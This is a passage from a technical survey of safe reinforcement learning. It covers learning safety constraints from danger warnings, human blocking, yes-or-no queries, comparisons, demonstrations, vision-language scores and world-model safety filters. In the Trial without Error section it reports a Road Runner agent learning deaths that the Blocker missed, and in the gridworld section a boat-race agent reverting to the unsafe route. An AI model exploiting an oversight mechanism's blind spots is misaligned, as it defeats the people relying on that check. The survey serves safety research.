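In nearly all of these experiments, a program produced the labels from a cost function or hazard rule the researchers already had. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) learns from comparisons of segments and one safe-or-unsafe bit per trajectory, and also takes its labels from the benchmark's cost function, to keep labelling errors out of the results. A human reviewer might consistently miss some kinds of danger, and redistributing the labels wouldn't reveal those dangers.

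### Language models that infer rules from warnings

A language model can sometimes find the cause from far fewer labels, because it learned about boxes, buttons and supervisors in pretraining. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), a model writes a plan of action for a gridworld. A program carries out the plan and returns one bit per step, set to 1 if the action was dangerous. After three episodes, the model reads the plans, rewards and warnings and writes a list of at most ten rules, which it follows in the next three episodes. Only the list carries over, since the model's weights never change.

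Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with three random seeds each, in four of the gridworlds described earlier and a fifth called Whisky and Gold. The table gives Claude's median hidden scores in the last of three rounds. The comparison agent also revised its rules, but saw only the visible reward. The last column comes from a separate test in which half of all harmless steps triggered a false warning.

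| Gridworld | What triggers a genuine warning | Score with warnings | Score without warnings | Share of score kept with false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Pushing a box into a corner | 43 | 35 | 81% |
| Off-switch | Pressing the button that disables the switch | 42 | 38 | 100% |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing the forbidden tile while the supervisor is away | 25 | 17 | 41% |
| Boat race | Sailing the wrong way round | 20 | −10 | 100% |
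| Whisky and Gold | Picking up an item that randomises most later actions | 44 | 44 | 100% |

The warnings helped in every world except Whisky and Gold, where the visible reward was enough. In the side effects task, the model correctly concluded that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe. Gallego reports that safe behaviour appeared within one or two rounds, or 5 to 15 episodes. The median number of warnings in Claude's last round was zero in all five worlds. With three seeds, the median can be zero even if one run goes badly, and one of the runs with the box triggered three warnings in its last three episodes.

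The model also reached safe behaviour in three of the gridworlds when the signal was pooled into a single bit per episode, though it took longer in two of them. Prior knowledge probably explains much of its speed, as the gridworlds have been public since 2017. Gallego leaves open how well the method would work in an unfamiliar environment.

False warnings at 50% of harmless steps lowered the score by 15% on average, though the effect varied widely between worlds. With false warnings at only 5% of harmless steps, the boat race score fell from 20 to −10. Even if the other four worlds kept their full scores, the average drop would be 30%, twice the drop at the 50% rate. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings mislead the model, while many make it look for patterns across episodes. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

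Gallego tested only false alarms but expects missed dangers to be worse because they leave blind spots. The agent without warnings gives some idea of what happens when every danger is missed. Its feedback included the line "No safety warnings" after every episode, dangerous or not. In the boat race, it began with the safe route and switched to the wrong direction within two rounds.

There is also an objection that the method is circular, because anyone who can build a reliable source of warnings must already know what is dangerous and could write the rules directly. Gallego replies that it is easier to recognise a dangerous action than to explain why it is dangerous or what to do instead. For example, a reviewer might notice that a push went wrong without realising that the direction of approach mattered.

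This is a fair reply when the reviewer can see the harm. But in the experiments, the program generated the warnings from the hidden scoring function. A reviewer who didn't know that a box in a corner was a problem would have given no warning, and the model would have had no basis for writing a rule about it.

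## Asking people and watching experts

People can often foresee danger, so they can label an action before the agent takes it, without waiting for a first violation. They can block the action, answer a question about it, judge an imagined or recorded episode, or show the agent how to do the task safely.

### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a person between the agent and the environment. At every step, the person sees the current state and the action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, defined as unacceptable under any circumstances, the person sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The program records every proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions and then permanently replaces the person.

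The Blocker stops any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. A designer can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn its task.

Two of the researchers oversaw three Atari games. They watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about the first 4.5 hours, and then the Blocker ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours. Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

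| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

Another group of agents was penalized for each catastrophe but never blocked. Their catastrophe rate fell but didn't seem to be approaching zero. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%, so it had to keep relearning the penalty. An accurate signal after every violation was therefore not enough to stop them. The Blocker had finished training, so it couldn't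 forget in this way.

The Blocker's main failure was in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and earn more points. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably seen few similar examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

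A good test score would not have ruled this out. A Blocker that catches all 120 catastrophes in a test could still miss up to 2.5% of similar ones, by the rule of three. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once per hundred episodes, so that miss rate would allow about one catastrophe every 4,000 episodes. But the calculation assumes that the agent's attempts resemble the test examples. In Road Runner, the agent earned more reward whenever it found a death that the Blocker didn't recognise, so training favoured the cases that the Blocker missed.

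### Why safer agents take longer to label

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

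The agent often attempted catastrophes because it was new to the game. Once it learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or nearly a year of eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off ledges in many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms.

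They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, which would lower $\rho$. This is reasonable only while a person blocks every dangerous action. They also suggest calling the person back only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. The program that decides when to call would then have to recognise every new danger.

All three games were chosen so that an overseer could prevent a catastrophe at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent the loss, the overseer would have to recognise unrecoverable states, which takes skill at the game. The environment also has to be slow enough for a person to react.

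### Asking about an action before taking it

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) let the agent ask its questions between episodes instead of during them. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that should stay off the stairs, avoid electrical cords and leave its owner's possessions alone. The owner answers yes-or-no questions about whether an action is safe in a given state. The robot can ask only about states it has visited, but it can ask about actions it hasn't tried, so it can stop near the stairs and later ask whether rolling forward would have been safe.

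Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate safety functions. Each candidate labels every combination of state and action as safe or unsafe. After the owner has given a set of answers $D$, the remaining candidates are those that agree with all of them:

$$\mathcal V(D)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ f(s,a)=c\ \text{ for every } (s,a,c)\in D\}.$$

For each action $a$, the region of disagreement is the set of states where the remaining candidates give different labels:

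$$\mathrm{RD}^a(D)=\{s:\ f(s,a)\ne f'(s,a)\ \text{ for some } f,f'\in\mathcal V(D)\}.$$

SABRE queries an action only in states where the candidates disagree, because the answer would add no information elsewhere.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner starts five steps from the top of the stairs and knows that rolling forward is safe only beyond some unknown distance. It stays still during its first episode and asks about rolling forward, which the owner says is safe. In the next episode, the robot rolls to four steps away, stops, and asks again. It continues like this until it is one step away, where the owner says that rolling forward is unsafe. The robot has found the edge with five questions and without falling. It couldn't save questions by asking about a middle distance first, because it hadn't been there yet.

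The margin rule couldn't use a yes-or-no signal that described only the robot's current cell, but SABRE can use yes-or-no answers because they describe the robot's next action.

The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. List the policies that are safe according to every remaining candidate, along with a baseline policy.
2. Train one of these policies to reach the region of disagreement, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward of 1 for each step spent there.
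3. Run this policy for a number of episodes, and ask about every action on which the candidates disagree in the states it visited.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1 with the new answers.

After the last round, SABRE trains a policy for the real reward, using only policies that every remaining candidate considers safe.

A simpler method would have the agent pursue the real reward from the start and ask a question whenever it reached an uncertain state. Bennett and colleagues point out that the agent might rarely visit the states that would settle the uncertainty, so they could not find a good limit on how long the method would take or how many questions the agent would ask.

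SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action during training, and with high probability its final policy earns within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, but the bound on the number of questions grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the bound on episodes by at least ten and the bound on questions by only about 1.5.

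These results depend on the assumptions that the true safety function is one of the candidates, the owner's answers are all correct, and the agent knows a baseline policy, such as staying still. The bounds also require limits on the complexity of the environment and of the candidates.

In a small simulated test with five steps per episode and four actions, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and ended with a nearly optimal policy. It asked questions about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is about 70 questions if those pairs include only the actions it took, or 280 if they include all four actions in every state.

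Bennett and colleagues call the assumption about the candidates a major limitation. Suppose every candidate for the vacuum cleaner depends only on the distance to the stairs, but the robot also slides on wet floors. After enough questions on dry floors, the remaining candidates all agree that rolling forward is safe from two steps away. The region of disagreement is then empty, so when the floor is wet, the robot rolls forward without asking.

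### Judging imagined episodes

With SABRE, the robot has to be near the stairs before it can ask about them. In 2020, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues introduced ReQueST, which has a person label behaviour that has never happened. It uses a model of how the environment responds to actions, trained on previously recorded data, to generate imaginary episodes, and chooses those whose labels are likely to be most informative. A neural network learns from the person's labels to predict rewards and recognise unsafe states before the agent begins training.

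Reddy and colleagues' method lets a person label a car crash as unsafe without anyone crashing a car. They tested it on a simple navigation task and a car-racing video game, with simulated users providing the labels.

The labels can only be as good as the imagined episodes. If the recorded data contain no icy roads, the model may predict that a car will take an icy corner normally, and a person who sees this prediction has no reason to call it unsafe. Collecting the data for the model can also be risky.

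### Comparing recorded episodes

People can find it easier to say which of two episodes was safer than to score either one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a cost function from such comparisons and from a safe-or-unsafe label for each episode. They use recorded episodes, so any harm in them has already happened.

The standard approach, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people usually prefer the episode with the lower cost, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of episode $\tau$, the probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

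$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))}} .$$

A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99%. Li and colleagues treat the safety label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is 0, so safe episodes should have negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs.

Comparisons rank episodes well but give little information about how much their costs differ. Suppose nine episodes have a true cost of 10 each, and a tenth has a cost of 200 because one collision led to many more. The average is 29, which is over a limit of 20. A learned cost function could give the bad episode a cost of 30 and still get every comparison and safety label right. The average learned cost would then be 12, so the agent would appear to satisfy the constraint.

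Li and colleagues address this with what they call a dead zone. The learned cost of an unsafe episode must exceed a positive number $\delta$ instead of 0, which pushes these costs higher. During training, they adjust $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share in new labels.

They gave each method 20,000 queries. For their own method, 18,000 of these covered recorded episodes from an agent trained with the true cost, and the other 2,000 covered new episodes collected during training. A program generated all the answers from the true cost. These are the average reward and cost on three navigation tasks:

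| Task and cost limit | Trained with the true cost | Comparisons with a dead zone | Comparisons without a dead zone | Method of Chirra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | Reward 23.5, cost 20.7 | Reward 23.4, cost 18.5 | Reward 24.3, cost 27.0 | Reward 5.8, cost 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | Reward 4.8, cost 36.2 | Reward 3.2, cost 34.9 | Reward 4.1, cost 41.9 | Reward 1.1, cost 20.1 |
| Buttons, 40 | Reward 9.0, cost 38.3 | Reward 8.7, cost 37.5 | Reward 9.0, cost 50.8 | Reward −2.0, cost 4.3 |

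The dead zone brought the average cost below the limit in all three tasks. However, Li and colleagues prove only that it raises the learned costs of unsafe episodes, not that the new costs are correct. In their tests, $\delta=1$ worked well and $\delta=2$ made the agent too cautious. They also assume error-free answers. A person would have to tell whether a robot had spent 19 or 21 of its 1,000 steps in danger, which is easy for a program but very hard by eye.

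In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) also tested their algorithm with real human answers. People watched pairs of recorded driving clips, said which car had done its task better, and separately labelled each clip safe or unsafe. The algorithm trained a policy directly from these answers, without first learning a cost function. On average, 85% of the policy's behaviour at intersections and in U-turns was safe, compared with 77% when people gave only an overall preference that combined safety and performance. Asking about safety separately therefore seems to help. The test was small, with ten drives per method in each of three runs, and 15% unsafe behaviour would still be far too much on a real road.

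Gong and colleagues also prove that their safety score on the recorded clips is close to the score on new clips from the same source. They say this supports safety after deployment, but the theorem doesn't cover the situations that a deployed policy itself generates, which may be quite different from those in the recordings.

### Inferring constraints from experts

Sometimes an expert can do a task safely but can't write down the rules. On a motorway, for example, a safe gap between merging cars depends on the speed, the traffic and the weather. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such rules from recordings of experts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that many of these methods share. The program trains an agent to maximise reward, finds states that the agent visits and the expert doesn't,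 and adds some of them to a list of forbidden states. It then retrains the agent with this list, and repeats these steps until the agent behaves like the expert.

Most methods decide what to forbid with a maximum-entropy model. It assumes that an expert usually prefers high rewards but chooses with some randomness, so that each extra unit of reward makes a route $e$ times as likely, or about 2.7 times. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states, the probability of a route $\tau$ that avoids $C$ is

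$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z_C},\qquad Z_C=\sum_{\tau'\ \text{avoiding}\ C}e^{r(\tau')} .$$

Any route through $C$ has probability zero. Forbidding a state that the expert never visits removes terms from $Z_C$, which raises the probability of the routes the expert did take. The increase is largest when the forbidden routes have high rewards, because they would otherwise have high probability.

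Suppose a hospital porter makes five deliveries through the main hallway, which has a reward of 10, and never uses a side corridor, a shortcut with a reward of 12. An unconstrained porter would take the shortcut 88% of the time, and the chance of avoiding it five times in a row would be about 1 in 40,000, so the learner has good reason to treat the corridor as forbidden.

If the corridor is longer and has a reward of 7, an unconstrained porter would avoid it in all five deliveries 78% of the time anyway, so the recordings provide almost no evidence about whether it is dangerous.

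Even here, forbidding the corridor makes the recordings slightly more probable. If the methods maximised only this probability, they would forbid everything the porter never did, so they also add a penalty for each forbidden state and look for the smallest set that explains the expert's behaviour. With five deliveries, a moderate penalty would keep the longer corridor out of the set. If the corridor is dangerous, the agent will learn this only when a delivery to a different ward makes it the quickest route.

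More recordings can cause the opposite mistake. Under the model, an unconstrained porter has less than a 1% chance of never using the longer corridor in 100 deliveries, so the learner may conclude that the corridor is dangerous. That conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that porters choose with some randomness, because a porter who always takes the quickest route would leave the same recordings.

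Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) write in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is reasonable to infer that a place is unsafe if no expert visits it. This works in their robot tasks because they designed the rewards to attract robots to the forbidden side. The same rule would work poorly for the longer corridor.

### Why the reward has to be known

The porter example also assumes that the learner knows the reward for each route. Otherwise, the learner couldn't tell from the recordings whether the porter avoided a shortcut because it was dangerous or because it was unpleasant.

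Whether the learner infers a forbidden state or a penalty matters when conditions change. In an example from Liu and colleagues' survey, the shortest path earns 10, but the expert always takes another path that earns 9. The learner can explain this equally well by forbidding a state on the shortest path or by subtracting, say, 2 from its reward. If the expert's path later earns only 7, an agent that learned the forbidden state still takes it, while an agent that learned the penalty switches to the shortest path, which it values at 8.

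Knowing the reward still isn't enough to identify the true constraint. The same survey shows three different forbidden regions that all explain one set of expert paths, and calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. Choosing the smallest region that fits narrows the possible answers, but the true region may be larger.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and tries to infer the reward. Without constraints, a learner using the maximum-entropy model can identify the reward, except for certain adjustments that never change the best policy. They prove that the learner generally can't do this when the expert is at the limit of a safety constraint.

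In their example, an expert chooses repeatedly between two actions. The second is worth 2 more than the first, so an unconstrained expert would choose it 88% of the time. But a safety rule allows it at most 75% of the time, so the expert chooses it exactly 75% of the time. A learner that ignored the rule would calculate the difference in reward as

$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx 1.1 .$$

A learner that knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because any larger difference would lead to the same behaviour. If the limit later rises to 95%, the expert would choose the second action 88% of the time. An agent that had settled on a difference of 1.1 would stay at 75%, and one that had settled on 5 would rise to 95%.

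Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, under their assumptions, an inferred reward is guaranteed to carry over to slightly different environments and arbitrary safety limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Such a match is possible if the designer knows enough about the form of the reward, for instance that it combines a few suitable features.

### Learning from forty demonstrations

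*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate how closely a state resembles those in the demonstrations, rather than trying to identify the constraint. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives less of the normal reward and more of a penalty. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a corresponding state in the demonstrations, which encourages the agent to return to familiar states. On the porter's deliveries, SafeQIL would discourage using the side corridor whether the corridor was dangerous or just longer.

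They recorded people controlling simulated robots with a keyboard, and used 40 demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. None of the demonstrations incurred any cost. The table compares the trained agents with an unconstrained agent and with VICRL, a method from Liu and colleagues' benchmark paper that estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Unconstrained agent | SafeQIL | VICRL |
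|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | Reward 11.4, cost 0 | Reward 27.5, cost 49.2 | Reward 5.3, cost 34.2 | Reward 21.9, cost 63.0 |
| Point robot, circle | Reward 24.3, cost 0 | Reward 58.8, cost 392.2 | Reward 27.1, cost 29.3 | Reward 26.3, cost 5.5 |
| Car, buttons | Reward 14.1, cost 0 | Reward 19.5, cost 299.3 | Reward −3.8, cost 70.1 | Reward −14.1, cost 34.7 |
| Car, push | Reward 7.5, cost 0 | Reward 1.5, cost 245.4 | Reward −0.6, cost 57.2 | Reward −9.1, cost 55.8 |

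SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent, but never to zero. VICRL had a lower cost in three of the four tasks, but its reward collapsed in two of those three. In three of the four tasks, the human demonstrators earned more reward than SafeQIL and incurred no cost.

The costs in the table come from tests after training. SafeQIL also learns by acting in the environment, so on a physical robot it could cause damage before it had learned to stay close to the demonstrations.

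### Comparing the methods

The numbers of labels below come from very different tasks, so they show what each experiment used rather than which method is most efficient.

| Method | Human input in the tests | Risk while collecting labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking (Saunders and colleagues) | About 4.5 hours of continuous watching per game | Low if the person reacts in time; after the handover, it depends on the Blocker | The Blocker misses a danger that looks unfamiliar |
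| Questions between episodes (Bennett and colleagues) | Answers for about 0.2% of state-action pairs, from a simulated owner | None if the assumptions hold | All the candidates agree on a wrong answer, so the agent doesn't ask |
| Imagined episodes (ReQueST) | Labels from simulated users | None from the labelling, but recording data for the model may be risky | The model doesn't predict the harm, so the person never sees it |
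| Comparisons (Li and colleagues) | 20,000 simulated queries | The agent has already carried out the episodes, including unsafe ones | The learned cost is too low for rare, severe failures |
| Expert demonstrations (Papadopoulos and Vouros) | 40 human demonstrations per task | Low during the demonstrations, but the agent then explores for itself | The agent confuses what the expert avoided with what the expert didn't need |

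For a robot that could injure someone, blocking is the easiest method to justify at first, since it doesn't require a correct set of candidates or a good model. SABRE needs far less human attention, but designers can rely on its guarantee only if they can list the possible forms of the safety rule. Demonstrations are easy to collect if experts already do the job every day, and they could provide a baseline policy for one of the other methods.

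### Dangers that people don't recognise

All of these methods depend on what people know. In the warehouse with the hidden cable, an overseer who doesn't know about the cable has no reason to block either passage, and an owner who doesn't know about it would call both safe when answering SABRE's questions.

Demonstrations can make this worse. If workers have always used passage X, a learner will treat recordings of them as evidence that X is safe, even if the workers have been damaging the cable for years.

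But experts sometimes avoid a danger without knowing why. Suppose every driver in the warehouse uses passage Y because their trainer did, and nobody remembers the cable under X. If X is clearly shorter, inverse constrained reinforcement learning can infer that it is off limits, even though no one could have labelled it unsafe. If X is longer, the drivers still avoid the cable, but their recordings provide little evidence that X should be forbidden.

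## Using pretrained vision models and world models to flag danger

A program that recognised danger in camera images would cost much less than paying a person to watch the agent for months. Researchers have tried to build one from vision-language models, which compare an image with a written phrase, and from world models, which predict what will happen after an action.

### Scoring an image against a phrase

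CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on captioned pictures brings the embeddings of a picture and its own caption close together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives the usual way to turn this into a training signal for an agent:

$$r_t=\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(o_t),\,f_L(l)\big),$$

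where $f_I$ and $f_L$ are the two networks, $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, $l$ is the phrase, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The model is "frozen", which means that it doesn't learn anything more while the agent trains.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, used CLIP to warn a simulated racing car about barriers. The environment's own cost is 1 on each step of contact, with a limit of 25 per episode, so it comes too late to prevent the first crash. CLIP compares the view from the car with four captions about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The program rescales the similarity to the danger captions to between 0 and 1, averages it over a batch of episodes to get $\bar c_{\text{vlm}}$, and adds a term to the usual update of the penalty $\lambda$:

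$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_1(\hat J_C-d)+\eta_2(\bar c_{\text{vlm}}-\tau)\big).$$

Here $\eta_1=0.035$, $\eta_2=0.01$ and $\tau=0.5$. The agent also earns a small bonus when the image resembles the safe captions. A confidence score scales this bonus. The score is close to 1 when the image matches one group of captions much better than the other.

Tetteh and Fleming argued that the danger score rises several steps before a collision, which lets $\lambda$ rise before collisions accumulate. Their full method was the only one in the comparison to earn a substantial reward on the hardest racing track while mostly staying within the cost limit. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, it cut the share of catastrophic episodes (those with more than four times the permitted cost) from 41% to 26% in medium traffic.

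### Checking the method again

The new term in the update is very small. The average danger score on the racing track was 0.624, so the term adds $0.01\times0.124$, or about 0.001. A typical cost, 15 above the limit, adds about 0.5. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) returned to the method in September in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They replayed the logs of 189 training runs with the term removed, and $\lambda$ changed by at most 0.0004. They also point out that averaging discards the timing of the warnings. Even a perfect detector of imminent crashes would give this update only one number per batch.

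The danger score didn't anticipate collisions either. When images from the last 1 to 40 steps before a contact were compared with other contact-free images, the score was higher for the image before the contact in only 20% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the time window and the agent. A useful score would be higher in well over half.

The gains in MetaDrive also moved. These are the catastrophe rates in the two papers:

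| Traffic | June: without CLIP, with CLIP | September: without CLIP, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30%, 35% | 14%, 33% |
| Medium | 41%, 26% | 26%, 28% |
| Hard | 33%, 31% | 32%, 19% |

Two sets of agents trained with the same settings differed by 7 to 8 percentage points, so part of the change is probably chance. The improvement in hard traffic is large enough to detect, but 29% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5% without it, so some of these cars may have avoided collisions by driving less. The June paper also described its test roads as held out from training, but the simulator maps those road numbers back to training roads.

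On the racing track, the reward in the June paper came almost entirely from the CLIP bonus. The full method averaged a reward of 31.8 with the bonus and 0.06 without it. In 1,000 test episodes across several methods, no car completed any of the track's seven stages. The methods with lower costs were mostly those whose cars travelled less far.

### What the score was measuring

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming applied the CLIP scores to recordings of agents that had never received them, so the scores couldn't have influenced the driving. In 180 episodes with 130 separate collisions, the confidence score began to fall about 20 steps before contact. It therefore gave some warning, but apparently not because CLIP recognised the barrier. The score fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away, but when the hazard was close the fall was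 only 0.34, which is compatible with no fall at all.

Their explanation is that all eight captions describe a car on a racetrack. When the car turns away from the track, the image matches this scene less well, and a crash often follows. Several changes to the captions support this:

- Negating the safe captions hardly changed the fall in their score.
- Captions about unrelated scenes reversed it.
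- The two captions that name a collision without describing the track showed no clear change.
- A score based only on what the eight captions have in common kept 73% of the original effect.

In the version of CLIP used for the experiments, safe captions are as similar to danger captions as they are to each other. A larger version separates the two groups better, and its danger score did rise before contact, but the experiments didn't test whether it was responding to barriers. The warning also depended on camera position. It appeared only in the driver's view on the racetrack and only in overhead views in a different navigation task.

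They also trained agents in hard traffic with altered confidence scores. The catastrophe rate was 28% without CLIP, 19% with the original score, 21% with scores copied from another episode, and 18% with the confidence fixed at 0.85. The bonus therefore seems to help even when the confidence score is unrelated to the current image.

These tests cover two versions of CLIP and one generative model with 7 billion parameters, so a more capable model might do better. But the environment still supplied its own cost for every collision in all the training experiments, so they don't show that an agent could learn to avoid barriers from an image-text score alone. Developers who want to use such a score can repeat the two most informative checks by running it on recordings from an agent that never received it and training a control agent that receives a constant instead.

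### Filtering actions with a world model

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the latent safety filter. In one example, a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets. It is easy to recognise a spill in a photograph but hard to write down which movements will cause one.

The filter has four parts:

1. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state.
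2. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state $z'$ for each possible action.
3. A failure margin $\ell(z)$, learned from images labelled safe or unsafe, is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
4. A safety value $V(z)$ estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on.

The value satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

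Suppose nothing has spilled and the margin is 0.8. If lowering the bag leads to a state with a value of 0.5 and pulling it higher leads to a state with a value of −1, the current value is 0.5. If every action leads to a value of −1, the current value is also −1, because a spill is unavoidable. The filter can therefore identify unrecoverable states even when only the spills are labeled.

The robot learns $V$ from predicted futures, so it doesn't need to spill anything more to learn it. When the robot acts, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the value of that result is at or below a threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest value. The filter reduced failures by 64% compared with an unfiltered robot that had learned by imitation.

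Someone still has to define failure. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user defines it while the robot is running, by supplying an image of the outcome to avoid. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses a vision-language model to judge the futures that a world model predicts, which again raises the question of what those judgements measure.

World models can also replace the environment's cost signal during training. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy on predicted video and updates the penalty using predicted contact probabilities. Its rate of collision-free success in simulation was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative. The contact predictor learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of tasks, half of which included collisions. The method therefore still needs a safety signal, but at an earlier stage, where a simulator can supply it.

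### Failures missing from the data

A world model can be badly wrong about events that its training data doesn't contain. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on recordings of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. When they used it to predict a route into that area, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place, so a filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

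Their solution is to treat unfamiliar predictions as unsafe. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree on transitions like those in the data and disagree on others. If $u$ is the amount of disagreement and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold, the new margin is

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ k(\varepsilon-u)\},$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. With $k=1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $u=1.4$, the margin is at most −0.4, so the filter counts the prediction as a failure however safe the predicted image looks. They choose $\varepsilon$ from other recordings so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but it doesn't limit the share of new dangers that the filter misses.

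They tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results cover 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| The same, with unfamiliar predictions treated as unsafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

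Failures fell by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but the new filter overrode about five times as many actions.

This approach helps with dangers that the robot has never met, but not with those it has met often without a label. In the warehouse with the hidden cable, thousands of crossings would make the dangerous passage very familiar, so the networks' predictions would agree and the filter would let the robot through.

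The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and Seo and colleagues' filter let the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly, by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next camera image. Recent errors determine a radius $q$, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then uses the lowest safety value within that distance of its new prediction $\hat z$:

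$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z).$$

If the predicted state has a value of 0.4 but another state within the radius has −0.1, the filter intervenes. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter intervenes less. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately and the car turned away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested their method on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the camera images reached the model ten steps late, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with a vase, the filter by Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures when the world model didn't match the environment, but it often left the robot stuck. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive because it has to observe an error before it can adapt. It would also miss damage that doesn't change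 the images, because the prediction would match the next image.

### States that share one encoding

An ordinary camera can't show every danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot that had to heat wax without letting it go above 72 °C. The safety filter let the wax overheat in 17 of 20 trials when it used only an ordinary camera, but in none when an infrared camera was added.

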